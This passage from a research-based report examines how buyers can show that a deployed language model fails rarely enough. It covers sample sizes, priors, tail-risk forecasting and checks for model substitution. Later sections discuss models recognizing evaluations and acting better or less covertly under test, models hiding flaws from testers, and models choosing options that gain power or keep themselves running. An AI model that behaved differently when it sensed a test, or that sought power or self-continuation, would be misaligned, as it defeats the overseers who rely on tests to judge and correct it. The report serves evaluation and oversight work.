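| A model at this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
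| The odds have fallen to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

Kaur compared these requirements with eight public test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 items. Seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% for a failure rate of 1%, but none is large enough for a rate of 0.1%. A model with a 0.1% failure rate would show no failures 59% of the time on AdvBench and 12% of the time on the largest suite. A developer that sees no harmful outputs in 520 prompts should therefore also report an upper bound on the failure rate, which is one in 174.

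Comparing two models is harder. If one fails on 1% of prompts and the other on 0.5%, the suites have between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

The audit covers only the size of the suites. Kaur assumed the failure rates, and two of the eight suites don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's safe prompts measure needless refusals, and SafetyBench asks multiple-choice questions. A buyer may also be unable to place a seller's result in the table. In nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one case in which a harm rate was reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

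When failures are rare, a single failure is more informative than a test without any. On a test of 520 prompts, this holds for failure rates below about one in 750, and above that rate the test without failures is stronger evidence. A dangerous answer that testers can reproduce also establishes that the model is capable of giving it, which no test without failures can do.

### Do Kaur's limits hold?

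The formulas treat every prompt as an independent trial, although test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Suppose AdvBench consisted of 52 families of ten similar prompts. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1, a model with a 1% failure rate would pass every prompt 2.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent. With a correlation of 0.6, roughly the lowest figure implied by the reworded requests in EU-Agent-Bench, it would pass every prompt 28% of the time. Kaur acknowledges that clustering raises the boundary. The table therefore overstates what many benchmarks can show, but not what a hospital can show by drawing each message separately from its log.

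Kaur also assumes a fixed scoring rule, but a buyer can change it. The hospital could count near misses, such as every answer that understates the urgency of a symptom, whether or not the patient could have died. If near misses are 100 times as common as critical failures, the hospital can exclude a critical rate of one in 100,000 with 2,995 trials free of near misses, instead of 299,572 free of critical failures. But the ratio would probably have to come from other assistants, and this one might make few small mistakes about urgency and still give a fatal answer about a drug.

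The limit of 100,000 trials is the easiest assumption to challenge. OpenAI's deployment simulation used automated graders on about 700,000 conversations. At that size, the boundary falls to about one in 500,000, or two critical failures a year at the hospital. Developers can therefore test for rarer failures than Kaur's example suggests, provided that their graders recognize them. But the boundary falls only in proportion to the number of trials, and most buyers can't afford even 100,000.

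### Adding evidence from before the test

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from the 1993 conclusion that most of the confidence must come from the prior, and is meant to make that prior defensible. The assessor states only what the evidence available before the test supports. The method then finds the lowest confidence after the test that any prior consistent with that statement would give. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) sets out the calculation.

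Suppose engineering evidence makes the hospital 90% sure that the critical failure rate is at most one in 10 million, and it wants to claim a rate of at most one in 100,000. Write θ for the 90%, ε for the lower rate and b for the higher. The worst prior puts the favorable 90% exactly at ε, where clean trials are slightly less likely than at zero. It puts the other 10% just above b, where a model that breaks the claim is most likely to pass. After n clean trials, the confidence in the claim is therefore at least

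θ(1 − ε)^n / (θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n).

After 2,995 clean trials, the hospital's confidence has risen from 90% to 90.3%. Reaching 95% takes about 75,000 clean trials, a quarter of what the hospital would need without the engineering evidence.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes how the same method can give the probability of completing a given number of further uses without failure. In this example, the choice of prior affects that probability far more than the 2,995 trials do. The chance of a year without critical failures was 0.3% with the uniform prior. With this method, it is at least 81.4% before the test and at least 81.6% after it.

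So the hospital needs a justification for the 90%. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019), a reply to Kalra and Paddock, points out that driverless cars normally include safety subsystems, whose development and verification can support prior confidence. In a medical assistant, a fixed program that checks doses could provide similar support. It is much harder to see what could justify prior confidence in the language model itself, and a buyer with black-box access can't inspect the seller's evidence. If the right figure were 50%, the hospital would be only 68% confident after the 75,000 trials without a failure.

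The seller might offer its record with earlier models as evidence. After ten successes in ten attempts, a formula in Littlewood and Strigini gives an 11 in 12 chance (about 92%) that the next attempt succeeds, if the buyer knew nothing about the seller's success rate beforehand. That is enough for the example, but each success would have to be a model known to meet the one-in-10-million requirement, and the new model would have to resemble the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such resemblance for software.

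The calculation also assumes that the assistant and its use stay the same. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list post by a co-author of the reply to Kalra and Paddock, agrees that such assumptions "are normally wrong". The post defends the calculation as a check on overoptimism, because evidence that wouldn't support a claim under ideal conditions won't support it under real ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to trials that may be correlated, so the assumption of independence is easier to drop than the assumption that nothing changes.

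### Tests that separate good models from bad ones

A buyer can also get more evidence from each trial. Kaur extends the ceiling to deliberate attacks, counting a whole campaign as one trial. Suppose a doctor and a pharmacist spend a day trying to get fatal advice from the assistant. If they would succeed against 90% of models with a dangerous flaw and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is flawed by nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to reduce the odds as much at a failure rate of 0.1%.

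The benefit depends on the gap between the two success rates. A team that succeeds against 90% of flawed models and 85% of acceptable ones provides less evidence in five campaigns than the first team does in one. If it succeeds equally often against both, its failure to break a model provides no evidence. Sellers who advertise their attackers' success rate usually report only one of these rates.

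To measure the first number, the hospital needs assistants known to have a dangerous flaw, perhaps because someone planted it. Even if the team finds the flaw in ten out of ten such assistants, the 95% lower bound on its success rate is only 74%. The hospital must also assume that a real flaw is about as easy to find as a planted one, and that the assistant doesn't hide its flaws during testing. The second number is harder to measure because it requires assistants known to be acceptable. A campaign that finds no flaw makes a particular kind of flaw less likely, but it doesn't tell the hospital how many deaths to expect in a year.

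### Making a failure less harmful

Finally, a buyer can arrange the service so that it doesn't depend on an extremely reliable model. Littlewood and Strigini cite a guideline for British nuclear power under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that need more protection must get it from separate safety mechanisms.

The hospital could put a checker between the assistant and the patient. About 30,000 trials without a potentially fatal answer would show, with 95% confidence, that the assistant gives such an answer to at most one message in 10,000. If the checker then stops all of 299 potentially fatal answers, this shows with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of them. Together, the two results show with at least 90% confidence that at most one message in a million leads to a potentially fatal answer reaching a patient.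 Showing the same limit directly, at the same confidence, would take about 2.3 million trials without a failure.

This works only if the 299 dangerous answers resemble the ones the assistant will give in use. Those are too rare to collect in advance, so the hospital will have to write examples or provoke the assistant into giving them. Any difference between these examples and real ones could matter because separately built programs tend to fail on the same inputs, which Littlewood and Strigini attribute to some inputs being harder than others. A language model used as the checker may make the same error about a drug as the assistant. A fixed table of maximum doses is less likely to contain that error, but it covers only doses.

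The hospital could also send every question about symptoms or medicines to a nurse. These questions make up a quarter of the messages in its log, and the patients who send them would still wait two days for a reply. But the assistant could no longer give fatal advice on the questions that the hospital's filter recognizes. The hospital would then have to test how many questions the filter misses. Such misses are much more common than fatal advice, and a few thousand trials can measure their rate.

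## Estimating failures too rare to observe directly

Even if a nurse or a checker screens the assistant's answers, the hospital may want to know how often the assistant would give a potentially fatal one. A pass-or-fail test on a few thousand messages is far too small to estimate this rate. Several recent methods get more information from each trial by recording a graded quantity instead of a pass or a failure, such as the probability that a message draws a fatal answer or a score for how bad the answer was. These quantities vary even when no trial fails, and the pattern among the highest values gives some idea of how often they would reach the point of failure.

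Engineers plan flood defenses in much the same way. A city with a century of river levels has probably never recorded a 1-in-1,000-year flood, so its engineers fit a curve to the highest recorded levels and extend it. However carefully they fit the curve, they have to assume that it holds beyond those levels. Each method for language models adds its own assumption, and most require more access to the model than a buyer has.

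### Extending a line through the riskiest messages

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, score each message by its elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behavior in question. If a question about a drug draws a fatal answer once in 10,000 attempts, a single test answer would almost certainly pass, yet the question is far more dangerous than one that draws a fatal answer once in ten billion attempts. The researchers aim to forecast the highest elicitation probability among the n messages the model will receive in service, where n is much larger than the number tested.

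The forecast starts by turning each elicitation probability p into a score,

s = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p and can take any value, positive or negative. A theorem about extreme values says that the maximum of many independent draws tends, under fairly general conditions, toward one of three kinds of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the right one here is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. For high scores, the share of messages that score above s is then approximately

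e^(−(s − μ)/β),

where μ and β are constants to estimate from the data. The most dangerous message in n is roughly the one that only a share 1/n of messages exceed. Setting the expression equal to 1/n gives s = μ + β ln n, a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of n. In terms of the elicitation probability itself, this is

−ln p = e^(−μ) × n^(−β).

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They chose the Gumbel distribution partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve during training, so the choice is a plausible guess rather than a proven result.

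Suppose the hospital measures elicitation probabilities for 1,000 messages. One message in 100 has a probability of at least one in a million (10^−6) of drawing a fatal answer, and the worst of the 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000 (10^−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4 in size, and under the formula it shrinks by a third of its remaining size with every further tenfold increase in the number of messages.

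| Share of messages at least this dangerous | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 15 | forecast |

Even the worst message in a typical year would probably get a safe answer. But over a million messages, the small chances add up to an average of about 1.3 potentially fatal answers a year, and roughly a three in four chance of at least one. If the hospital had simply collected one answer to each of its 1,000 test messages, it would have had a 99.9% chance of seeing no potentially fatal answer. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the total risk could be high even though no single query was likely to cause a failure.

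The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the worst of the 1,000 messages had an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for the worst message in a million would drop from one in 15 to about one in 780. A tenfold error in that one measurement would therefore change the forecast roughly fiftyfold. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two helps somewhat, but Jones and colleagues warn that their forecasts still vary with which messages are in the test.

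### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

Jones and colleagues checked the method on cases where they could measure the answer. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries about each, all meant to draw out harmful instructions. The targets were two Anthropic models from 2024 and their base models. They used the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

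When forecasts extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the settings, 72% were that close, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. For forecasts at 50,000 queries, increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error from a factor of nearly 160 to about 23.

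A forecast that is too low is the more dangerous error, because it makes a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also tried a simpler method that fits one bell curve to all the scores, and its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Typical queries are evidently a poor guide to the worst ones, which is a good reason to fit the line only to the highest scores.

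The forecasts were more accurate for the share of queries that are very dangerous. These forecasts used tests in which no query had reached a set threshold, such as an elicitation probability of 50%. The average error was a factor of six or seven, compared with a factor of 2,000 or more for the bell curve. A hospital could use this type of forecast to estimate how many patients will send a message that the assistant usually gets wrong.

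The method also worked on inputs that weren't attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose between two options, one of which gained power for the model, kept it running or moved its data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by five percentage points on average. But a model's multiple-choice answer may differ from what it would do in open conversation.

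### What a buyer would have to measure

Most of these experiments relied on token probabilities, the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word or fragment of a word. A tester can use them to calculate the chance that the model writes a particular harmful sentence without ever seeing it do so. Jones and colleagues used this method for their main forecasts. For other forecasts, they calculated the probability of a key word in that sentence, which also requires the tester to write the start of the model's answer. A buyer can use either method only if the seller's interface allows it.

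The probability of the fixed sentence may also be a poor guide to the probability of the failure it represents, because a model can tell a patient with chest pain to stay at home in thousands of ways.

With ordinary black-box access, the buyer has to send each message many times and count the failures. Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 10,000 queries and sampling 100 to 500 answers to each. They scored the answers by searching for a keyword. Their forecast of the highest elicitation probability was wrong by 17 percentage points on average. In three cases out of four, they correctly predicted whether that probability would exceed 50%.

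That took at least a million answers, and it worked because some queries failed fairly often. With 100 answers to a message, the smallest nonzero failure rate a tester can record is 1%. The worst message in the hospital's example fails once in 10,000 attempts, so the hospital would need about 100,000 answers to that message alone to see ten failures, and it wouldn't know in advance which message to concentrate on. Jones and colleagues suggest dropping messages early when they are clearly not among the worst, but this would help only after the worst ones had begun to fail. A buyer can therefore use the method to forecast failures that some test messages already provoke occasionally, provided a program can score the answers. The buyer needs token probabilities to forecast failures that no test message provokes in a few hundred attempts.

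### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Eshra and colleagues grade the response instead of the message, and their method, RareTrap, needs nothing beyond prompts and responses. It uses subset simulation, a technique that engineers developed to estimate very small probabilities of failure. Subset simulation writes the probability of a severe result as a product of larger probabilities. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are increasingly severe results, each of which includes the next, then

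P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂).

One of their results shows how this works. They wanted the probability that Qwen3-14B, an open model, would write a response of at least 20,000 tokens to a random prompt. Of the first 1,000 responses, the longest tenth had at least 440 tokens. They then collected 1,000 responses from prompts that reached 440 tokens, and the longest tenth of those had at least 645. Among 1,000 responses from prompts that reached 645 tokens, 33.1% went all the way to 20,000. The estimate is therefore

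0.1 × 0.1 × 0.331 = 0.00331,

or about one prompt in 300. Since each stage reuses 100 responses from the one before, the whole estimate took 2,800 responses.

The hard part is finding new prompts that already meet the latest threshold. Eshra and colleagues build every prompt from 200 random numbers, which they convert into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a second model, the surrogate. To get a new prompt, they slightly change the numbers behind one that met the threshold and send the result to the model under test. If the response also meets the threshold, they keep the new prompt. Otherwise, they count the old one again. The changes follow a rule that preserves the original distribution of the numbers, so the shares from different stages can be multiplied.

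The gain is modest in this example because 2,800 ordinary random prompts would have produced about nine of the long responses. The gain grows as failures become rarer. For a failure probability of one in a million, the method would in principle need six stages and 5,500 responses, whereas ordinary sampling would produce one failure per million responses on average.

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for behaviors that waste computing power. They checked the open-weight models for excessively long responses and for responses that keep repeating the same short runs of tokens, and the commercial models only for excessive length. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning setting, reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a high setting, did so on about one in 3,000. These estimates required 1,900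 and 3,700 responses, respectively.

In the paper, estimating the probability of a severe behavior took only 200 responses for 16 of the 40 combinations of open model, surrogate and behavior. In all 16, at least a tenth of the first 200 prompts had already produced the behavior. Phi-4-reasoning, for instance, ran to 20,000 tokens on every prompt. When failures are this common, the method stops after the first stage and is just an ordinary random test. The other 24 combinations took between 1,900 and 3,700 responses.

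**Eshra and colleagues warn that their estimates are not rates of failure in deployment.** Forty tokens chosen by random numbers are little like what a patient would write, and the safety filter on Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked 73% of the initial prompts. The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of surrogate. One Nemotron model wrote excessively long responses to 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, and to 0.93% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. Both figures can be correct because they describe different populations of prompts. A buyer could still use such estimates to compare models by keeping the surrogate the same.

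The method's average over five runs agreed with ordinary random sampling in all four cases tested. The claimed accuracy applies only to the range of probabilities covered by these checks, so the six-stage estimate of one in a million has not yet been confirmed by sampling.

The hospital would need two more things to apply subset simulation to fatal answers. The first is a way to make small changes to real patient messages while keeping the overall mix realistic. Nobody can write down the probability that a patient will send a particular message, as they can for random numbers with a known distribution. The second is a score that rises gradually toward the failure. Length roughly does this when the failure is an overlong response, since a response has to pass 1,000 tokens on its way to 20,000. But an answer about a drug dose may be exactly right for one message and fatal for the next, with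 no slightly dangerous answers in between to guide the search. Nurses would also have to finish scoring each stage before the next could begin.

### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

A tester with the model's weights can make the failures more common and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this with importance sampling. They create an unsafe version of the model, collect k answers from it to one query, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the real model was to write it. The estimated probability of a harmful answer is

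(1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/U(x),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, P(x) is the probability that the real model writes x, and U(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does.

Suppose only one possible answer is harmful, and the real model writes it once in 10,000 attempts while the unsafe version writes it once in five. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives one in 10,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the tester would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

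Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by steering. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the average difference to that activity as the model writes. Too little steering produces few harmful answers, while too much produces answers that the real model would hardly ever write, which makes the estimate erratic. They therefore search for the best setting, and they can also blend the two versions or switch back to the real model after the first few tokens.

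Steering the model and computing the weights in the formula both require access to the model's internals, so a buyer can't use the method through an ordinary interface. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers could use the method. Otherwise, the seller or an independent auditor would have to run the calculation on the hospital's messages, and the hospital would have to trust the result.

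The tests used five fairly small open models and 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. With 500 samples, it could measure probabilities of about one in 10,000. Much smaller estimates are harder to trust. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of five in a trillion, which no practical amount of ordinary sampling could confirm.

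The method also assumes that the unsafe version produces every important kind of harmful answer reasonably often. If steering makes the model rude but no more likely to get a drug dose wrong, the estimate will usually leave out the dosing errors. An AI judge labels which answers are harmful, so the estimate also leaves out any failures the judge misses.

The results also show how little one wording of a question reveals about another. Angell and colleagues had a different model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in eight million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance with one of the rewordings. A hospital that measured a single wording of each question could be wrong about its patients' risk by a similar factor. Estimates over many wordings are more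 useful, since the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst risks among the other 70% well.

Other researchers calculate mathematically certain limits on the probability that a single prompt produces a harmful answer, given a rule for what counts as harmful. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) finds upper and lower limits by exploring the most probable answers first. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) finds only a lower limit, which can prove that a model is unsafe but not that it is safe. Both methods need the model's token probabilities, and the second also uses its internal activity.

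### A certificate for one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl propose a two-stage certificate so that regulators can rely on statistical evidence about AI systems. First, a public authority chooses an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs to which it applies. Then a statistical test calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. Anyone can repeat the test against the same published numbers, and a significant change to the system requires a new test.

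For the second stage they recommend RoMA, a tool for neural networks that classify inputs, such as the one that recognizes pedestrians in a car's braking system. RoMA takes an image that the network classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal distribution to these confidence scores and calculates how much of the distribution lies beyond the point of failure. A companion tool, gRoMA, repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

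RoMA can estimate very small probabilities because it models confidence scores with a normal distribution. Suppose the scores average 20% with a standard deviation of 5%, and the network fails when a score passes 50%. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, and about one value in a billion in a normal distribution lies beyond it. RoMA could therefore calculate a failure rate of one in a billion from only a thousand altered images. But if one altered image in 10,000 hits a flaw in the network and always fails, the thousand images would have a 90% chance of missing the flaw. The scores would then look normally distributed, and the true failure rate would be 100,000 times the calculated one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the sample can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness in this way.

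RoMA checks whether the scores look normally distributed and transforms them if they don't. For language models with random typing errors in the input, the scores often fail the check even after the transformation, and Levy and Perl say that no formal guarantee is then possible. They add that the estimates can still be accurate, citing an experiment in which RoMA estimated a model's robustness at 94.44% and the true value was 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with that model's failure rate of more than 5%, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

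That is the aviation limit, which they use in their worked example, an emergency braking system. They point out that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are necessary for 99% confidence, but they don't give the number. It is

ln(100) / (2 × (10^−9)²),

or about 2.3 × 10^18. At 1,000 samples a second, collecting them would take 73 million years. A direct test without failures needs ln(100)/10^−9 samples, about 4.6 billion, which would take 53 days at the same speed. That might be possible for a camera system if a program could check every result. The hospital would need 4,600 years of messages.

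The units also don't match, because aviation limits are set per hour and RoMA measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so one failure in a billion hours would mean about one in 10^14 images if the failures were independent. The braking example includes no measurements, so it doesn't show that any system could meet either limit.

A buyer can adopt the first stage without the second. The hospital's board has already done something similar by setting its two failure rates before the test. RoMA is of little use to the hospital because it needs confidence scores that a chat interface doesn't normally provide, and because a free-text answer has no single wrong alternative whose score it could record. An ordinary zero-failure test, at a failure rate the hospital is able to check, would be a sounder basis for its certificate.

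### Where the data run out

None of these methods can account for a kind of failure missing from the sampled inputs. The transplant patients' question about their drug makes up one message in 50,000 and would cause ten critical failures a year, but a sample of 1,000 messages has a 98% chance of not including it. If the question is absent, the line through the riskiest messages would still give a forecast of 1.3 potentially fatal answers a year, while the true number would be about 11. Measuring the other messages more precisely wouldn't correct the forecast, because they contain no information about the transplant drug.

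The hospital can reduce the danger by asking its specialists which kinds of question are missing and writing some for the test. If the assistant answers them badly, the hospital has found a problem it can deal with before launch. It still can't estimate the failure rate until it knows how often patients ask such questions.

A forecast can also fail when every kind of message is present in the sample but the pattern changes further into the tail. The theorem behind the Gumbel forecast describes what happens as the number of messages grows without limit, and doesn't establish whether the ten riskiest of 1,000 are far enough out for the line to hold. Riskier messages may be dangerous for a different reason. For example, the riskiest messages in the sample might be vague descriptions of symptoms, while the riskiest in a million might combine three drugs that seldom occur together. If the line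 bends after the last measurement, two very different tails will fit the data equally well.

The hospital can partly check for this with its own data. If it has measured 10,000 messages, it can make a forecast from a random 1,000 of them and compare it with the worst of the other 9,000. If the forecast is far off, the hospital has good reason to abandon the method. A good match would support extrapolating from 1,000 messages to 10,000, but not from 10,000 to a million. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 in their experiments. They think their forecasts could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 90,000 queries to a billion is a factor of about 11,000.

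The hospital is therefore safer acting on an alarming forecast than on a reassuring one. If the forecast is too high, the hospital may send some harmless questions to a nurse, and those patients will wait two days for a reply. If it is too low and the hospital has removed the nurse because of it, the hospital may not discover the error until a patient is hurt. Even if the line fitted to the measurements is wrong, the measurements still show which tested messages are most dangerous, so a pharmacist can read the worst ten and look for what they have in common.

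## Whether the model in service behaves as it did under test

Every calculation so far assumes that the assistant answers patients as it answered the test messages. This can fail in three ways. The model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. The seller may answer some of the hospital's messages with a cheaper model than the one it sold. Or the seller may update the model after the hospital has accepted it. A better acceptance test gives only limited protection against these failures. The hospital's best protection is to keep judging a random sample of the answers that patients actually receive.

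### Why more trials can't expose a change that comes later

Suppose one assistant breaks a safety rule in 0.5% of its answers, both under test and in service. Another behaves identically under test but breaks the rule in 5% of its answers in service. Any set of test results is equally probable for both assistants, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the results can't change the hospital's odds. If the hospital believed beforehand that one assistant in 20 was of the second kind, it should still believe that after the test, whether it ran 462 trials or 462,000.

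Sequential and adaptive tests have the same limitation, because they choose the next step from earlier answers, and those answers also have the same distribution for both assistants. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that if acceptance is permanent and nobody checks afterwards, changing the test alone cannot guarantee a tighter upper bound on the later failures of a system that behaves normally until it passes.

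The argument assumes that the second assistant can distinguish a test from ordinary service. A model with fixed weights can do this only from its input. If the test messages come from the same distribution as the patients' messages, and arrive through the same interface with the same instructions, the model's failure rate must be the same on both. The rate can differ only if something in the input reveals the test, such as an invented patient with an empty record or a question about last winter's flu vaccine.

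### How well models recognize tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. Each model read 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions, and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the user wanted to get something done or to measure the model's performance. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another.

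They report the results as AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best: 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.83 for GPT-5.4. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well recognize tests better.

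Such an ability could distort the hospital's test. Suppose, as a bad case, that the model fails only on messages it classes as real. With an AUROC of 0.89, it would recognize roughly 81% of test messages and mistake 19% of real ones for tests, assuming that its ratings of test and real messages form bell curves of equal width and that it sets its threshold midway between them. If it failed on 2% of patients' messages, it would fail on only 0.48% of test messages, and the hospital would accept it 97% of the time. With an AUROC of 0.76, it would fail on 0.89% of test messages, and the hospital would accept it about three times in four.

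The hospital is probably in a better position than this. Many of the test transcripts came from published benchmarks, which don't look much like patients' messages. Li and colleagues also asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, if the models answered honestly. And they measured only whether models can recognize a test, not whether models behave differently when they do.

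The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. When the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about its situation, it acted covertly more often, and when they introduced reasoning about being in a test, it did so less often. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

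These findings could both be right, because recognizing a test can't affect every kind of failure equally. An assistant that skips a tedious check of the patient's record could start doing it when it recognizes a test, but one that lacks the correct maximum dose of a drug still couldn't supply it. The hospital's count of wrong medical facts is therefore less vulnerable to this problem than its count of skipped steps.

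### What realistic messages change

Realistic messages make a test harder to recognize. Li and colleagues gave six models conversations regenerated from real coding sessions, and the models called these conversations tests in about half of their answers. In a separate experiment, three leading models called several benchmarks tests in more than 83% of their answers. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

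Even in replayed conversations, the earlier replies keep the style of whichever model or person wrote them. In OpenAI's deployment simulation, the new model writes only the last reply. Li and colleagues found that the earlier style still affected the ratings after they had replaced the last nine messages. The hospital's log has a similar flaw because nurses wrote all the earlier replies, whereas an assistant in service would see its own. Testing only on patients' opening messages would avoid this problem but miss failures that develop over several turns.

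A pilot in which nurses check every answer solves most of this problem. The hospital can pick its 462 answers at random from those the assistant has already written, so nothing could have marked the sampled messages as special when the assistant answered them. The seller still knows that a pilot is under way and can take more care over it than over ordinary service.

### Checking which model is answering

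*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as covertly using a different model from the one the customer is paying for. A provider might do this to save money or to spread the load when the advertised model is busy. The effect on patients depends on what share of messages the provider diverts. If the hospital's assistant fails on 0.5% of messages and the substitute on 5%, diverting a tenth of messages raises the overall failure rate to 0.95%. Diverting a third raises it to 2%, the rate at which the hospital would want to reject the assistant.

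Gao and colleagues proposed a statistical check in 2024, under the name model equality testing. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then asks whether the two sets of answers could have the same source. Their test measures the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which the texts agree. It then calculates

D = (average similarity within the service's answers) + (average similarity within the copy's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets).

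Suppose the copy answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, while the service answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30%. Two answers from the copy agree 82% of the time, two from the service agree 58% of the time, and an answer from the copy agrees with one from the service 66% of the time. D is then 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66, or 0.08. If both were the same model, D would be zero apart from chance. To find out how large D gets by chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate D each time.

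Partial substitution is much harder to detect because D depends on the square of the diverted share. If a provider in this example diverted a tenth of the requests, D would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates many answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, scores them along with the service's answer, and finds where the service's answer ranks. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. If the service's answers repeatedly rank near one end, the models differ.

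Both tests can run into trouble because honest providers don't all run a model in the same way. They use different temperatures, discourage repetition to different degrees and add their own system prompts. A test that compares every provider with a single reference may therefore accuse an honest one. Researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies designed *API-TAIL* (2026) to allow for these differences. It has three steps:

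1. Score each answer by how improbable it is under the advertised model, compared with a typical answer from that model.
2. Find the temperature at which the scores for the whole batch average about zero. This removes most of the differences between honest providers, which tend to shift all the answers together.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above average. The threshold for this count comes from running the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

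With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9% of the time. When a substitute model gave 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The two earlier tests, adapted and calibrated to allow for the same honest differences, never detected it in the main comparisons. The table gives results for this 10% substitution, with requests sent as an ordinary user would send them.

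| Advertised model | Substitute | Detected with 200 requests | Detected with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from an outside provider | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Cheaper model from the same family | 100% | 100% |

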